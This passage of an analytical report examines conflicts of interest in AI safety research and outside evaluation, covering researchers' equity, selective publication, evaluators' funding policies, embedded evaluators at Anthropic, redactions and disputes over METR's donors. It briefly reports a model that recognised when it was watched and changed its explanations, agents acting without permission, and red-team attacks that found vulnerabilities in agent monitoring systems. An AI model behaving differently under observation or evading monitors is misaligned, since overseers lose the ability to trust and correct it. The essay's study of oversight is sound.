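The first three lines help a reader judge how severe the conflict is, but they don't help much with judging the paper, because there is no formula for adjusting a test score to account for $2.4 million of unvested shares. The lines on review, withheld tests and independent checks are more useful because they give the reader something specific to request from Halden. For example, a regulator who learns that two tests are missing can ask for them.

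Disclosing exact holdings would also reveal much of a researcher's personal wealth, and could make her a target for criminals. Broad bands, such as "unvested shares worth $1–5 million", would be nearly as useful to readers. If almost everyone at a company falls into the same band, repeating it in every paper would help as little as disclosure does in the cancer trials where about 80% of authors had ties. The company could instead publish its usual pay and confidentiality terms once, and authors could then declare only what was unusual about their own position or the paper.

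A longer declaration might also backfire, as disclosure did in the coin-jar game. That risk is a reason to concentrate on the entries that somebody can check, though it isn't a good enough reason to hide the information.

### Why employees' research is still worth reading

Researchers employed by AI developers can study things that nobody else can, because they know how a model was built and may have its training data, unfinished versions of it and records of its internal use. Some of the most important safety questions, such as whether a model behaves differently during training, are very hard to answer from outside. Excluding these researchers because of their conflicts of interest would remove much of the available evidence along with the bias.

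Company researchers also sometimes publish findings that embarrass their employer. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that the model began to recognise when researchers were watching and changed its explanations. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* sets this beside a more flattering result from one of OpenAI's internal benchmarks, in which 3.4% of Astra's outcomes were misaligned, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers have more reason to believe the first finding, because OpenAI had little to gain from inventing it.

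In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models. Anthropic concluded that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. This is hard to explain as bias in Anthropic's favour. But the admission wasn't very damaging, since both companies had released newer models by then and each said its latest one had improved.

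An admission carries more weight the more it harms the company, and some apparent admissions do little harm or even help. The first of the 88 risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus is that its models have behaved in misaligned ways and may do so again. But companies that sell shares have a legal incentive to list anything that might go wrong, because investors who lose money will then find it harder to claim they weren't warned. General warnings about AI can also benefit a developer if they lead to rules that hold back cheaper competitors. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many of these safety views are "very genuinely held", but he also sees commercial considerations behind them. A specific finding about the company's own current product is usually better evidence than a general warning.

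### Results that never appear

Selective publication is a harder problem, because it can mislead readers even if every paper is accurate. Suppose ten teams at a developer each test a different safeguard, and five find that theirs works. The company publishes all five of those papers but only one of the five that report a failure. Readers see five successes and one failure, although only half of the safeguards work.

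Now suppose that another developer has only six teams, which find five successes and one failure, and publishes all six results. Its readers see the same results as the first developer's readers. Researchers at both companies could declare all their shares and bonuses, and the two sets of declarations could be identical, even though five in six safeguards work at the second company and only half work at the first.

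To correct for this, a reader would have to know how much more likely the company is to publish good news than bad. The first developer published all of its reassuring results and a fifth of its worrying ones, so good news was five times as likely to appear. Dividing the published ratio of good to bad results, five to one, by five gives the true ratio of one to one. But a reader can't learn how selectively a company publishes from an author's financial interests. A suspicious reader might distrust every paper from both companies, but would then doubt ten correct findings of success and still not learn about any of the four missing failures.

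A conscientious author can only partly fix this. The researcher at Halden could mention two withheld tests because her own team had run them and the company let her say so. She might not know about a worrying result from another team, and a developer that wanted to hide a result could also hide that it existed. Selection can also begin before any tests are run, if managers don't approve a project because they expect to dislike the answer.

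Medicine deals with part of this problem through public registers, where researchers describe a clinical trial before enrolling patients, so that others can notice if the results never appear. Developers' internal safety tests have no comparable register. The reports developers publish with new models cover some of the same tests from one release to the next, so a dropped test is easier to notice, but the company still chooses what to include.

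The other option is to let an outsider see the unpublished material. OpenAI did this after the Hugging Face attack, when it let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine its internal records. An outsider with such access could count the unpublished results, provided the developer doesn't decide which records they see and what they can publish.

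## What do outside evaluators disclose, and what keeps them dependent?

Developers usually decide who tests a model before release, how long they have, and what they can publish. Evaluators' conflict-of-interest policies deal mostly with money, and some are fairly strict. But an evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for the chance to test its models.

### Fees, free tokens and staff shares

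METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio all publish commitments on conflicts of interest, and the table compares the main ones. SecureBio is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology and how well their safeguards work. Developers charge for use of their models by the token, a chunk of text, so free tokens mean free use.

| | METR | Apollo Research | SecureBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from developers | None | Generally asks for fair market value | Sometimes asks for the cost of the assessment, sometimes takes nothing |
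| Fees that depend on results | None | Never | Never |
| Other support | Significant free tokens; no donations from frontier AI companies' employees | No other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate | No developer may have financial or organisational control over its work |
| Staff with shares or other financial interests | Reduces conflicts where possible | They sit out that evaluation | Discloses other conflicts relevant to the assessment |
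| Reporting | Discloses remaining conflicts in its assessments | Commits to accurate communication; redacts sensitive information | States in every public report whether it took funding |

Apollo has the clearest rule on staff shares. Anyone it considers to have a financial interest in a developer must stay out of evaluations of that developer. The published summary gives no threshold and doesn't mention spouses, so it is unclear whether a tester whose husband holds OpenAI options would be excluded from evaluating OpenAI. METR and SecureBio make more general promises in their summaries, and each has a longer conflict-of-interest policy.

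The argument for taking fees is partly practical. Apollo wants evaluation to resemble larger, established industries in which clients pay for assessments, at least until the field is ready for another mechanism. Fees let evaluators pay staff without fundraising, which helps because they recruit from the same small pool of people as the developers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *Quick takes* (posting as elizabethbarnes) that METR has to compete directly with AI companies for researchers and that fundraising limits its hiring to some degree. It is also a little odd for charities to pay to test the products of some of the world's most valuable companies.

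METR argues that independent funding has been crucial for pursuing the most promising research and helps keep the results accurate. If an evaluator refuses to tie its fees to results, a developer can't pay more for a reassuring report, but the main worry about fees is that the developer can still hire someone else next time.

Suppose an evaluator earns $1 million a year from each of four developers, and none of the money depends on its findings. It publishes a damaging report about one developer, which pays in full but doesn't renew. The evaluator has lost a quarter of its income without anyone breaking a rule. An accounting firm with thousands of clients loses little when one leaves, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so Apollo's comparison with established industries is less reassuring. Charging only for costs, as SecureBio sometimes does, doesn't help much, because most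 of an evaluator's costs are probably salaries.

METR's policy seems better for independence, and Apollo's seems better for growth. METR's approach also depends on finding enough donors who have no stake in the results, and donors probably could not support every evaluator the field needs.

Free tokens are a smaller problem than fees, but a developer can still withdraw them. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so losing one company's tokens could slow work unrelated to that company. Refusing them would also be strange, because METR would then be paying the companies whose models it examines. METR calls the free tokens "significant" but doesn't give a dollar value, so readers can't compare them with a fee.

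### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators' policies are hard to compare when each organisation decides what to mention. AEF-1 is a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, and is meant to give them common rules. SecureBio helped write it and has adopted it. METR's *Careers* page lists it among the standards METR has contributed to.

SecureBio describes its practice under five headings from the standard:

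- **Access and resources.** SecureBio tests versions as close as possible to the one the public will use, and asks for versions without safety filters or safety training. It reports which versions it received. If its access was inadequate for judging some capability or safeguard, it states this publicly.
- **Conflicts of interest.** It discloses any funding, or the lack of it, along with other relevant interests.
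- **Autonomy.** It chooses the methods and controls the analysis and text of its own public reports. Developers see these reports in advance so that they can point out confidential business information.
- **Methods and results.** It reports which tests it ran, with what tools and settings, how long it had access, and how a shortage of time or access probably affected its judgement of the risk.
- **Sensitive information.** It may withhold dangerous biological details or a developer's protected intellectual property, but developers have no authority to redact unfavourable findings. SecureBio states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

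The most useful part is the requirement to connect a limitation with the conclusion, as METR's assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shows. In September, METR (2026) published a summary of the tests it had used to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. The text came from Anthropic's system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its tests. METR had access for 10 business days and used five tasks. It said that the work was unpaid, that METR wrote the first draft, that Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and that METR signed off on the final version.

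Ten days is better than the three working days that the UK's AI Security Institute had with Claude Opus 4.6, but short tests still tend to make a model look less capable, and therefore less dangerous, than it is. A model can fail a task because the testers haven't yet found the right instructions or tools for it, so more time tends to reveal more ability. The deadline hardly matters if testers have already found a dangerous capability, but it matters a lot if they have found nothing.

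METR's note is also clear about money, but Anthropic's power to edit the text is harder to interpret, because it could be used to correct a misunderstood technical detail or to soften a conclusion. METR's signature is some protection against a softened conclusion, since METR could have refused to sign. For SecureBio's own public reports, developers are allowed only to identify confidential material, so readers have less to take on trust.

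SecureBio goes beyond AEF-1 in protecting its tests, and most of its precautions would have benefited FrontierMath. It regularly tests models on a holdout set that it shares with no one. It doesn't give developers the solutions to its private tests, even when it runs the tests on their behalf, and it reports only overall scores so that developers can't train for particular questions.

Evaluators wrote AEF-1 for themselves and report their own compliance, which is an obvious weakness. Such a standard also can't make a developer offer enough time or access. It may still help in negotiations, because an evaluator can refuse a bad contract by pointing to a rule that its competitors have also accepted. This works only if most competitors do accept it. Otherwise a developer can look for a less demanding evaluator, which is the kind of "race to the bottom" in quality that Apollo has committed to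 preventing.

### What earlier reports left out

Evaluators had a lot of room to improve their disclosure. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025. They deliberately chose reports on frontier systems, some by developers and some by outside organisations, so the sample was not random. For each of nine elements, they gave a report 0 for no information, 1 for a minimal account or 2 for a comprehensive one.

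The reports scored reasonably well on their own limitations (an average of 1.30) and on what was tested (1.25), but much worse on the evaluators' access and resources (0.35). The lowest average, 0.15, was for what the researchers call integrity, which includes how the evaluators were chosen, who paid them and what conflicts of interest they had. Only three reports disclosed anything on this, and they mostly described the terms for people who provided human scores for comparison.

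All three were developers' own reports, two from Google and one from Cohere. Every report from METR, Apollo and the government institutes scored zero for integrity. This omission is surprising because readers consult these organisations partly for their independence. Seven of the 20 reports gave some information about access or resources, but none gave a comprehensive account.

Staufer and colleagues scored only how thorough a report's explanations were, so a zero doesn't mean that the evaluator had a serious conflict or did poor work. A report could get full marks for stating that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why. The scores also leave out anything an evaluator disclosed elsewhere, such as on its website. The sample is now old, and METR's note on Opus 5.5 would almost certainly score above zero for both integrity and access.

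The researchers also interviewed ten people who work on evaluations or related policy. Some said that evaluators are currently judged informally, by their reputation and previous work. This might be enough for researchers in a small field where everyone knows each other, but it doesn't help an official outside that field much. Others said that evaluators leave out details about themselves because they are short of time or think the technical description is enough. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that fuller reports would take time away from testing, and that outsiders would still find it hard to check what evaluators disclosed. A small team with ten days of access can't easily spend two of them on paperwork, although much of the information, such as who paid, would take only a sentence.

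### Dependence without payment

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the large developers in this industry body use outside assessments "where appropriate". The developers decide when an assessment is appropriate, and this discretion can affect an evaluator's behaviour even if no one threatens it.

METR has been unusually frank about the effects. In early 2026 it examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating without permission. To keep good relationships while preparing the resulting *Frontier Risk Report*, it let any company leave the project silently any time before approving the use of that company's non-public information. A company that disliked METR's findings could have withdrawn, and readers can't tell whether a fifth company did.

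The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it calls this judgement subjective. Some interesting supporting details were therefore removed without notice. METR says none of the unmentioned redactions were important to its conclusions, but readers have to trust its judgement.

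METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. This is normally good editing, but it would favor the companies if METR was less strict with flattering claims. Readers probably lost more from METR's decision not to invite comparisons between the companies. A regulator with limited staff would want to know which of the four has the weakest safeguards.

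A reader commented under METR's post that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That is probably true as long as evaluation is voluntary. But the comment goes too far in suggesting that METR held back unflattering claims simply to preserve relationships. METR said it held them back because they were weak and of limited relevance. The companies also had less power than in some earlier projects. They couldn't block the public report, though METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response.

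Dependence hasn't stopped METR from criticising developers. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI doing AI research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how badly calibrated such answers can be. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. So at least one developer has kept working with an evaluator that criticised it, but we can't tell from this what METR would have written if it had needed nothing from Anthropic.

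METR's duty to protect secrets also limits what it can disclose about its own interests. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which apply to lab relationships and funding as well as to models. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are working on, and they use codenames for it. Companies would be unlikely to share models with an evaluator that talked about them freely. But if an evaluation ended without a report, the public might never hear of it, just as it might never hear of a developer's unpublished results, and an outside evaluator would be helping to keep the secret.

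### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Six days later Anthropic named Faculty, the consulting firm Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic would fund Accenture's work directly, but said that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources".

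Accenture completed its purchase of Faculty in March, adding more than 400 AI specialists, some of whom work on safety and evaluation. Faculty had already worked with several large AI labs, according to ChannelNews' *Anthropic et Accenture vont investir 2 milliards de dollars*. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that the evaluators would be able to follow models through training, look at decisions about how to build and release them, and speak directly to staff. Anthropic also pointed to Accenture's knowledge of how businesses and governments use AI.

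Accenture has that knowledge because of a business that also gives it a conflict of interest. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group to help large companies use Claude, and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture employees on it. A safety report that drove customers away from Claude could therefore reduce Accenture's sales as well as Anthropic's.

The fees are probably less of a worry. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, it would average $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture could survive losing the fees far more easily than a small nonprofit could survive losing its access. But the managers in charge of the project might still fear losing the contract, because their careers could depend on one that large.

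On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The letter, quoted in The Straits Times, set three minimum conditions. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should not have other significant business with them, and it should not accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

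The researchers did not ask evaluators to refuse all fees, so Apollo's policy is compatible with their condition on payment, and Anthropic's direct funding of Accenture could be too. Accenture would struggle to meet the condition on other business, because a plan to train 30,000 people to sell and install a developer's product surely counts as significant commercial business.

METR would seem to meet all three of the letter's minimum conditions, and Anthropic said it was discussing embedded work that METR would fund itself. But the conditions don't address METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, which have led critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, to question its independence.

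### Who controls the text?

Amodei had said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The Reuters report, carried by the Indian Express as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, also describes a contract, seen by Reuters, that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

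Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. In June, however, it still held approval rights over METR's write-up on GPT-5.6 Sol.

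Reuters' sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't check exactly what either company asked for. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a company can give up the right to approve a whole report but keep the right to remove confidential information from it. A broad enough definition of "confidential" would give the company much the same power as a right of approval.

The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable, because an evaluator might work for a competitor next month. But some of the precautions under discussion would make evaluators less independent. One proposal was to have a developer's employees watch the embedded team at work. Staff would probably be less willing to criticise their managers with a colleague in the room, especially so soon after the dismissals at OpenAI. Another was to bar an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That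 would protect secrets, but it could leave a small evaluator dependent on a single developer and afraid to annoy it.

By 8 October Anthropic had apparently become more flexible, according to one of the people who spoke to Reuters. On 14 October METR published its own proposal, which asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems, roughly on the same terms as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

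- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- The middle tier gets more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge these publicly.
- The top tier adds access close to an employee's, with similar rights to publish. METR was the only member in October.

These terms are much better for METR than the ones it had in June with OpenAI. Anthropic says it cannot veto publication, in a statement quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), though it can require redactions in narrow categories that it defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. That gives Anthropic a reason not to stretch the categories, since a public complaint from METR could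 embarrass it more than the text it wanted removed.

METR still can't see customer data, legally privileged material or, normally, the architecture of Anthropic's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic restricts information about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. The embedded team works apart from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This separation is a sensible way to prevent leaks without tying METR to one developer, but it prevents the colleagues best placed to spot a mistake from checking the evidence.

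SecureBio is in the lowest tier and has a weaker position. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish the result. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. SecureBio therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic during the review that Anthropic will use to decide whether to promote it to a higher tier. A trial period is still understandable, because an evaluator that doesn't know how a company works can easily misread what it sees.

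The arrangement could also conflict with SecureBio's principles, under which it controls the text of its public reports and developers can't suppress unfavourable findings. If Anthropic refused to approve the review as written, SecureBio would have to break either its agreement or part of its policy.

According to Clubic, Anthropic expects evaluators to have expertise, sufficient access, freedom to publish, and independence, meaning no shares in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. But the lowest tier doesn't provide freedom to publish, and Accenture, which Anthropic pays directly, doesn't look financially independent, at least for this project.

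The company compares its scheme with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that bank examiners work for the regulator. A bank doesn't choose them, negotiate over what they can see or decide which of them to promote to a higher tier.

### What Anthropic redacted in November

METR's next major report on Anthropic showed how much a developer can remove without a veto. METR studied the company from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. Anthropic describes this project as separate from the embedded evaluation. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80%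 of the acceleration to the use of AI, though that figure is very uncertain.

METR explains in the redaction summary of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

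This is far more informative than the unmentioned redactions in the *Frontier Risk Report*. Readers know that the published evidence is only part of the case and can treat the conclusion more cautiously. But nobody outside the two organisations can repeat the analysis. Anthropic had previously published an acceleration figure of 1.7 times, and METR explained that its own estimate was higher because it included unreleased models, which outsiders can't test. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

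Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that disclosing what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about.

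That is a serious argument, and someone with no financial interest in Anthropic could easily make it. But the safety reason and the commercial reason support the same redactions, so no one can tell from what was redacted which reason mattered more. The best available check would be for a second evaluator, with no stake in METR's reputation or Anthropic's share price, to see the full evidence and say whether it supports the conclusion.

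METR showed some signs of independence from Anthropic. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, and METR treated this as very weak evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

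It is harder to say whether the main finding hurt Anthropic. The news that its progress had doubled in speed might have been unwelcome, since its chief executive had just called for slower progress. But Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and some investors would have considered it excellent news.

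## Do ties through funders, former colleagues and spouses count?

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for embedded evaluators and proposed METR for the role. Within three days, critics argued that METR was too close to Anthropic to do it properly. METR takes no money from Anthropic, so the critics pointed to indirect ties through third parties, such as a donor who owns Anthropic shares.

### The critics' argument

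Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, made the most detailed case in a post on X, arguing that METR depends on Anthropic's success because METR's funders do (Bass, 2026). Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had put Anthropic shares into his charitable foundation, Good Ventures, and Bass valued them at more than $7.7 billion. According to Bass, Good Ventures funds most of a network of AI safety organisations. If Anthropic failed, METR could lose funding, and so could many of the organisations where its staff might work next.

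This could matter even if nobody instructs METR, because an evaluator who knows where the field's money comes from might go easier on Anthropic without noticing. Bass weakens his case by falsely claiming that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", but his argument doesn't depend on that claim.

The next day, Barrabi's *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s handpicked super-woke globalists* (2026), published in the *New York Post*, traced METR's origins to leading figures in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. It noted that Sam Bankman-Fried, later imprisoned for fraud, had followed the movement and been an early investor in Anthropic. David Sacks also questioned METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*.

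METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* quotes its conflict-of-interest policy, under which METR "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". METR also refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. In an earlier appeal for money, though, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. She added that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

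The stricter rule closes the most direct route for Anthropic's new wealth to reach METR. But the published wording doesn't mention former employees, who may still own shares. It also doesn't address Bass's main point, which is about donors who have never worked for Anthropic.

### Donors who own Anthropic shares

Bass's figure for the shares is plausible but probably a maximum. Protos, which did not check Bass's claims, reported that *Forbes* had put the donated stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic. A 0.8% stake would be worth $7.7 billion at investors' May valuation of $965 billion, and about $12 billion at the November flotation price.

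Bass also claims that these shares make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. The foundation's latest tax filing reports $10.1 billion in assets and doesn't list Anthropic by name. If $7.7 billion in Anthropic shares came on top of that, they would be about 43% of the total, or a little over half at the flotation price. So Bass may be right by now, but the filing doesn't prove it.

Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in the foundation, with "no personal benefit". This is a good answer to the suspicion of greed, but the foundation still has an interest in Anthropic's share price, because a higher price would let it fund more of the work he cares about.

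The argument is weakest in linking Good Ventures to METR. METR's list of donors includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that works closely with it. The list does include pooled funds, such as those of Longview Philanthropy, which combine money from several donors, and it mentions "many others", of whom it names only four. Some of Moskovitz's money may therefore reach METR, but the list doesn't show that any does, and it gives no amounts. Bass has better evidence of a tie to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which he accuses of spreading alarm about AI, because Coefficient Giving's archive records $3.7 million in grants to the center.

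Bass's post doesn't mention a shorter route by which Anthropic shareholders' money could reach METR. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the lead investor and Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, as another participant. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* lists Tallinn as the source of a 2025 grant to METR through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, worth $548,000 including matching funds. METR's donors also include Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt founded with his wife. If both men kept their shares, these donations came from Anthropic shareholders or their charities. But Tallinn's grant equals less than 1% of the $71 million in commitments that METR raised in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*.

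METR would have only a weak reason to protect Anthropic's share price even if one of its large donors held shares. Suppose Good Ventures gave METR $10 million a year, and a damaging METR report lowered the share price by 10%. At Bass's valuation, the foundation would lose about $770 million, roughly 4% of its assets. If it then cut every grant by 4%, METR would lose $400,000 a year. Losing access to Anthropic's models would probably hurt METR much more.

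A more realistic worry is that a donor who disliked the report might withdraw the whole $10 million. Someone at the foundation would have to punish an evaluator for doing its job, and neither Bass's post nor Protos describes such pressure.

### The 2022 grant, a marriage and a shared house

METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, and became independent in 2023. In 2022, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended about $1.5 million in grants to ARC. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister.

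If Karnofsky had a say in the ARC grants, he arguably had a conflict of interest, since his wife's company might one day benefit from a friendly evaluator. But the conflict would have been his rather than ARC's, and it concerned money that ARC received four years before the dispute. Fortune (2025) reported that Karnofsky had joined Anthropic in January 2025 to help develop its safety strategy. He now has an obvious interest in what METR concludes, but a grant from 2022 doesn't give him any influence over METR.

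Dario Amodei, Karnofsky and Christiano also once shared a house. Open Philanthropy disclosed this in 2017 when it announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, where Amodei and Christiano then worked. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister. In 2023 Christiano became one of the first trustees of a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, and he left the following year. These ties connect to METR only through Christiano, who hired Barnes to lead the team at ARC but doesn't run METR.

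A former job at an AI company matters more if the evaluator still owns shares in that company. El Destape reports that METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Someone who left Anthropic for METR could still hold vested shares worth millions of dollars, and would gain if the share price rose. That would be a more serious conflict than anything in Bass's post. METR commits to disclosing in the relevant assessment any conflicts that it can't remove, so readers can check there for shares that its testers own.

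### Shared membership of a movement

Effective altruism is harder to treat as an interest. Many people at METR, Anthropic and their funders have some connection with it, but it doesn't push an evaluator in one direction. Someone who fears that AI could kill everyone might favour Anthropic as the most careful developer, or condemn it for building the technology at all. Bero and Grundy's test is that a conflict should have a fairly predictable direction, so the belief doesn't count as a conflict under it.

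The effective altruism movement provides people with friends, jobs and donors, which they can lose. An evaluator whose next employer and closest friends are all on good terms with Anthropic has more at stake than someone who has only read the same books. So it seems better to ask evaluators about particular jobs and friendships than about whether they are effective altruists. That label would tell readers very little, and people who dislike the movement would probably read too much into it.

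### Where to set the limit

Under the medical rules, METR's researchers would have to declare almost none of the alleged ties. The last row of the table is a hypothetical case included for comparison.

| Tie | How it reaches METR | Who could gain | Would the medical rules require a declaration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures' Anthropic shares | Through the foundation's wealth and then its grants, if it funds METR | The foundation and its grantees | The ICMJE form would name a donor that supported the work, but not the donor's shares |
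| Tallinn's 2025 grant | One grant, through a fund | Tallinn, if he kept his shares | Same as above |
| 2022 grant to ARC | Through METR's former parent | METR's predecessor, in 2022 | No, it is more than 36 months old |
| Karnofsky's marriage | Through that grant | Karnofsky and his wife | No, since neither works for METR |
| Shared house | Through Christiano, who hired Barnes | Nobody in particular | No |
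| Effective altruism | Shared beliefs and contacts | People whose careers depend on the movement | Not for membership alone, though the form covers leadership roles in advocacy groups |
| A METR tester's own Anthropic shares | Directly | The tester | Yes |

These rules count what a researcher or their immediate family receives, and usually only when it comes directly from the company. MIT's policy on research conflicts (2017), for example, adds up the money a researcher gets "from a single entity". If Anthropic's success makes a foundation richer and the foundation then pays the researcher, the entity is the foundation, not Anthropic. Anthropic's own standard, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), has a similar gap. It requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate, but whether equity held by an evaluator's donor matters depends on how one reads the standard's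 separate ban on financial dependence.

Widening the rule produces too many declarations. Suppose one in ten people in AI safety works at Anthropic, and evaluators have to declare any friend there. If friendships were random, an evaluator with ten friends in the field would have about a 65% chance of needing to declare one. If the rule also covered former colleagues, and the evaluator had 50 of them, the chance would be over 99%. Almost every report would then carry the same declaration, and readers would learn to skip it, even in the rare case where it mentioned something serious.

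Under its *Editorial standards and ethics*, the AI publication Transformer bars reporters from directly covering a company where their spouse works, but lets them write about its competitors if they disclose the relationship. Transformer discloses romantic and financial ties but not friendships. Reporters also can't own funds that focus on AI, which is stricter than most of the medical rules.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* covers close friends, but staff declare them to the legal team, not to the public. This seems right for friendships, because a lawyer who knows the details can ask for a second reviewer, whereas a stranger reading "the author has friends at Anthropic" can't do much with it. The policy's public summary is about staff members' private interests, so it would cover Karnofsky's marriage but not a foundation's $7.7 billion in shares, which is the tie that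 worries Bass most.

A reasonable public rule for evaluators might adopt the medical rules on personal and family interests and add one for donors. An evaluator could name every donor that provides more than, say, 5% of its income, and state whether that donor owns a significant stake in any developer the evaluator tests. It would have to ask the pooled funds that support it where their money came from. The rule would not cover the old house or the 2022 grant. It would settle whether METR depends on Moskovitz, which can't be determined from Bass's post or METR's current donor list.

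### Can METR's conduct test the suspicion?

If METR were protecting Anthropic, its reports on Anthropic should be gentler than its reports on other developers with similar problems. The closest comparison available is between two tests of the systems that companies use to catch misbehaving AI agents. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems and found "several novel vulnerabilities". In October it published a similar three-week test at OpenAI, by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, which found "a number of novel vulnerabilities". METR doesn't seem to have treated Anthropic more gently. But the tests were months apart and the systems were different, so if Anthropic's were much weaker, similar-sounding summaries could still hide some favouritism.

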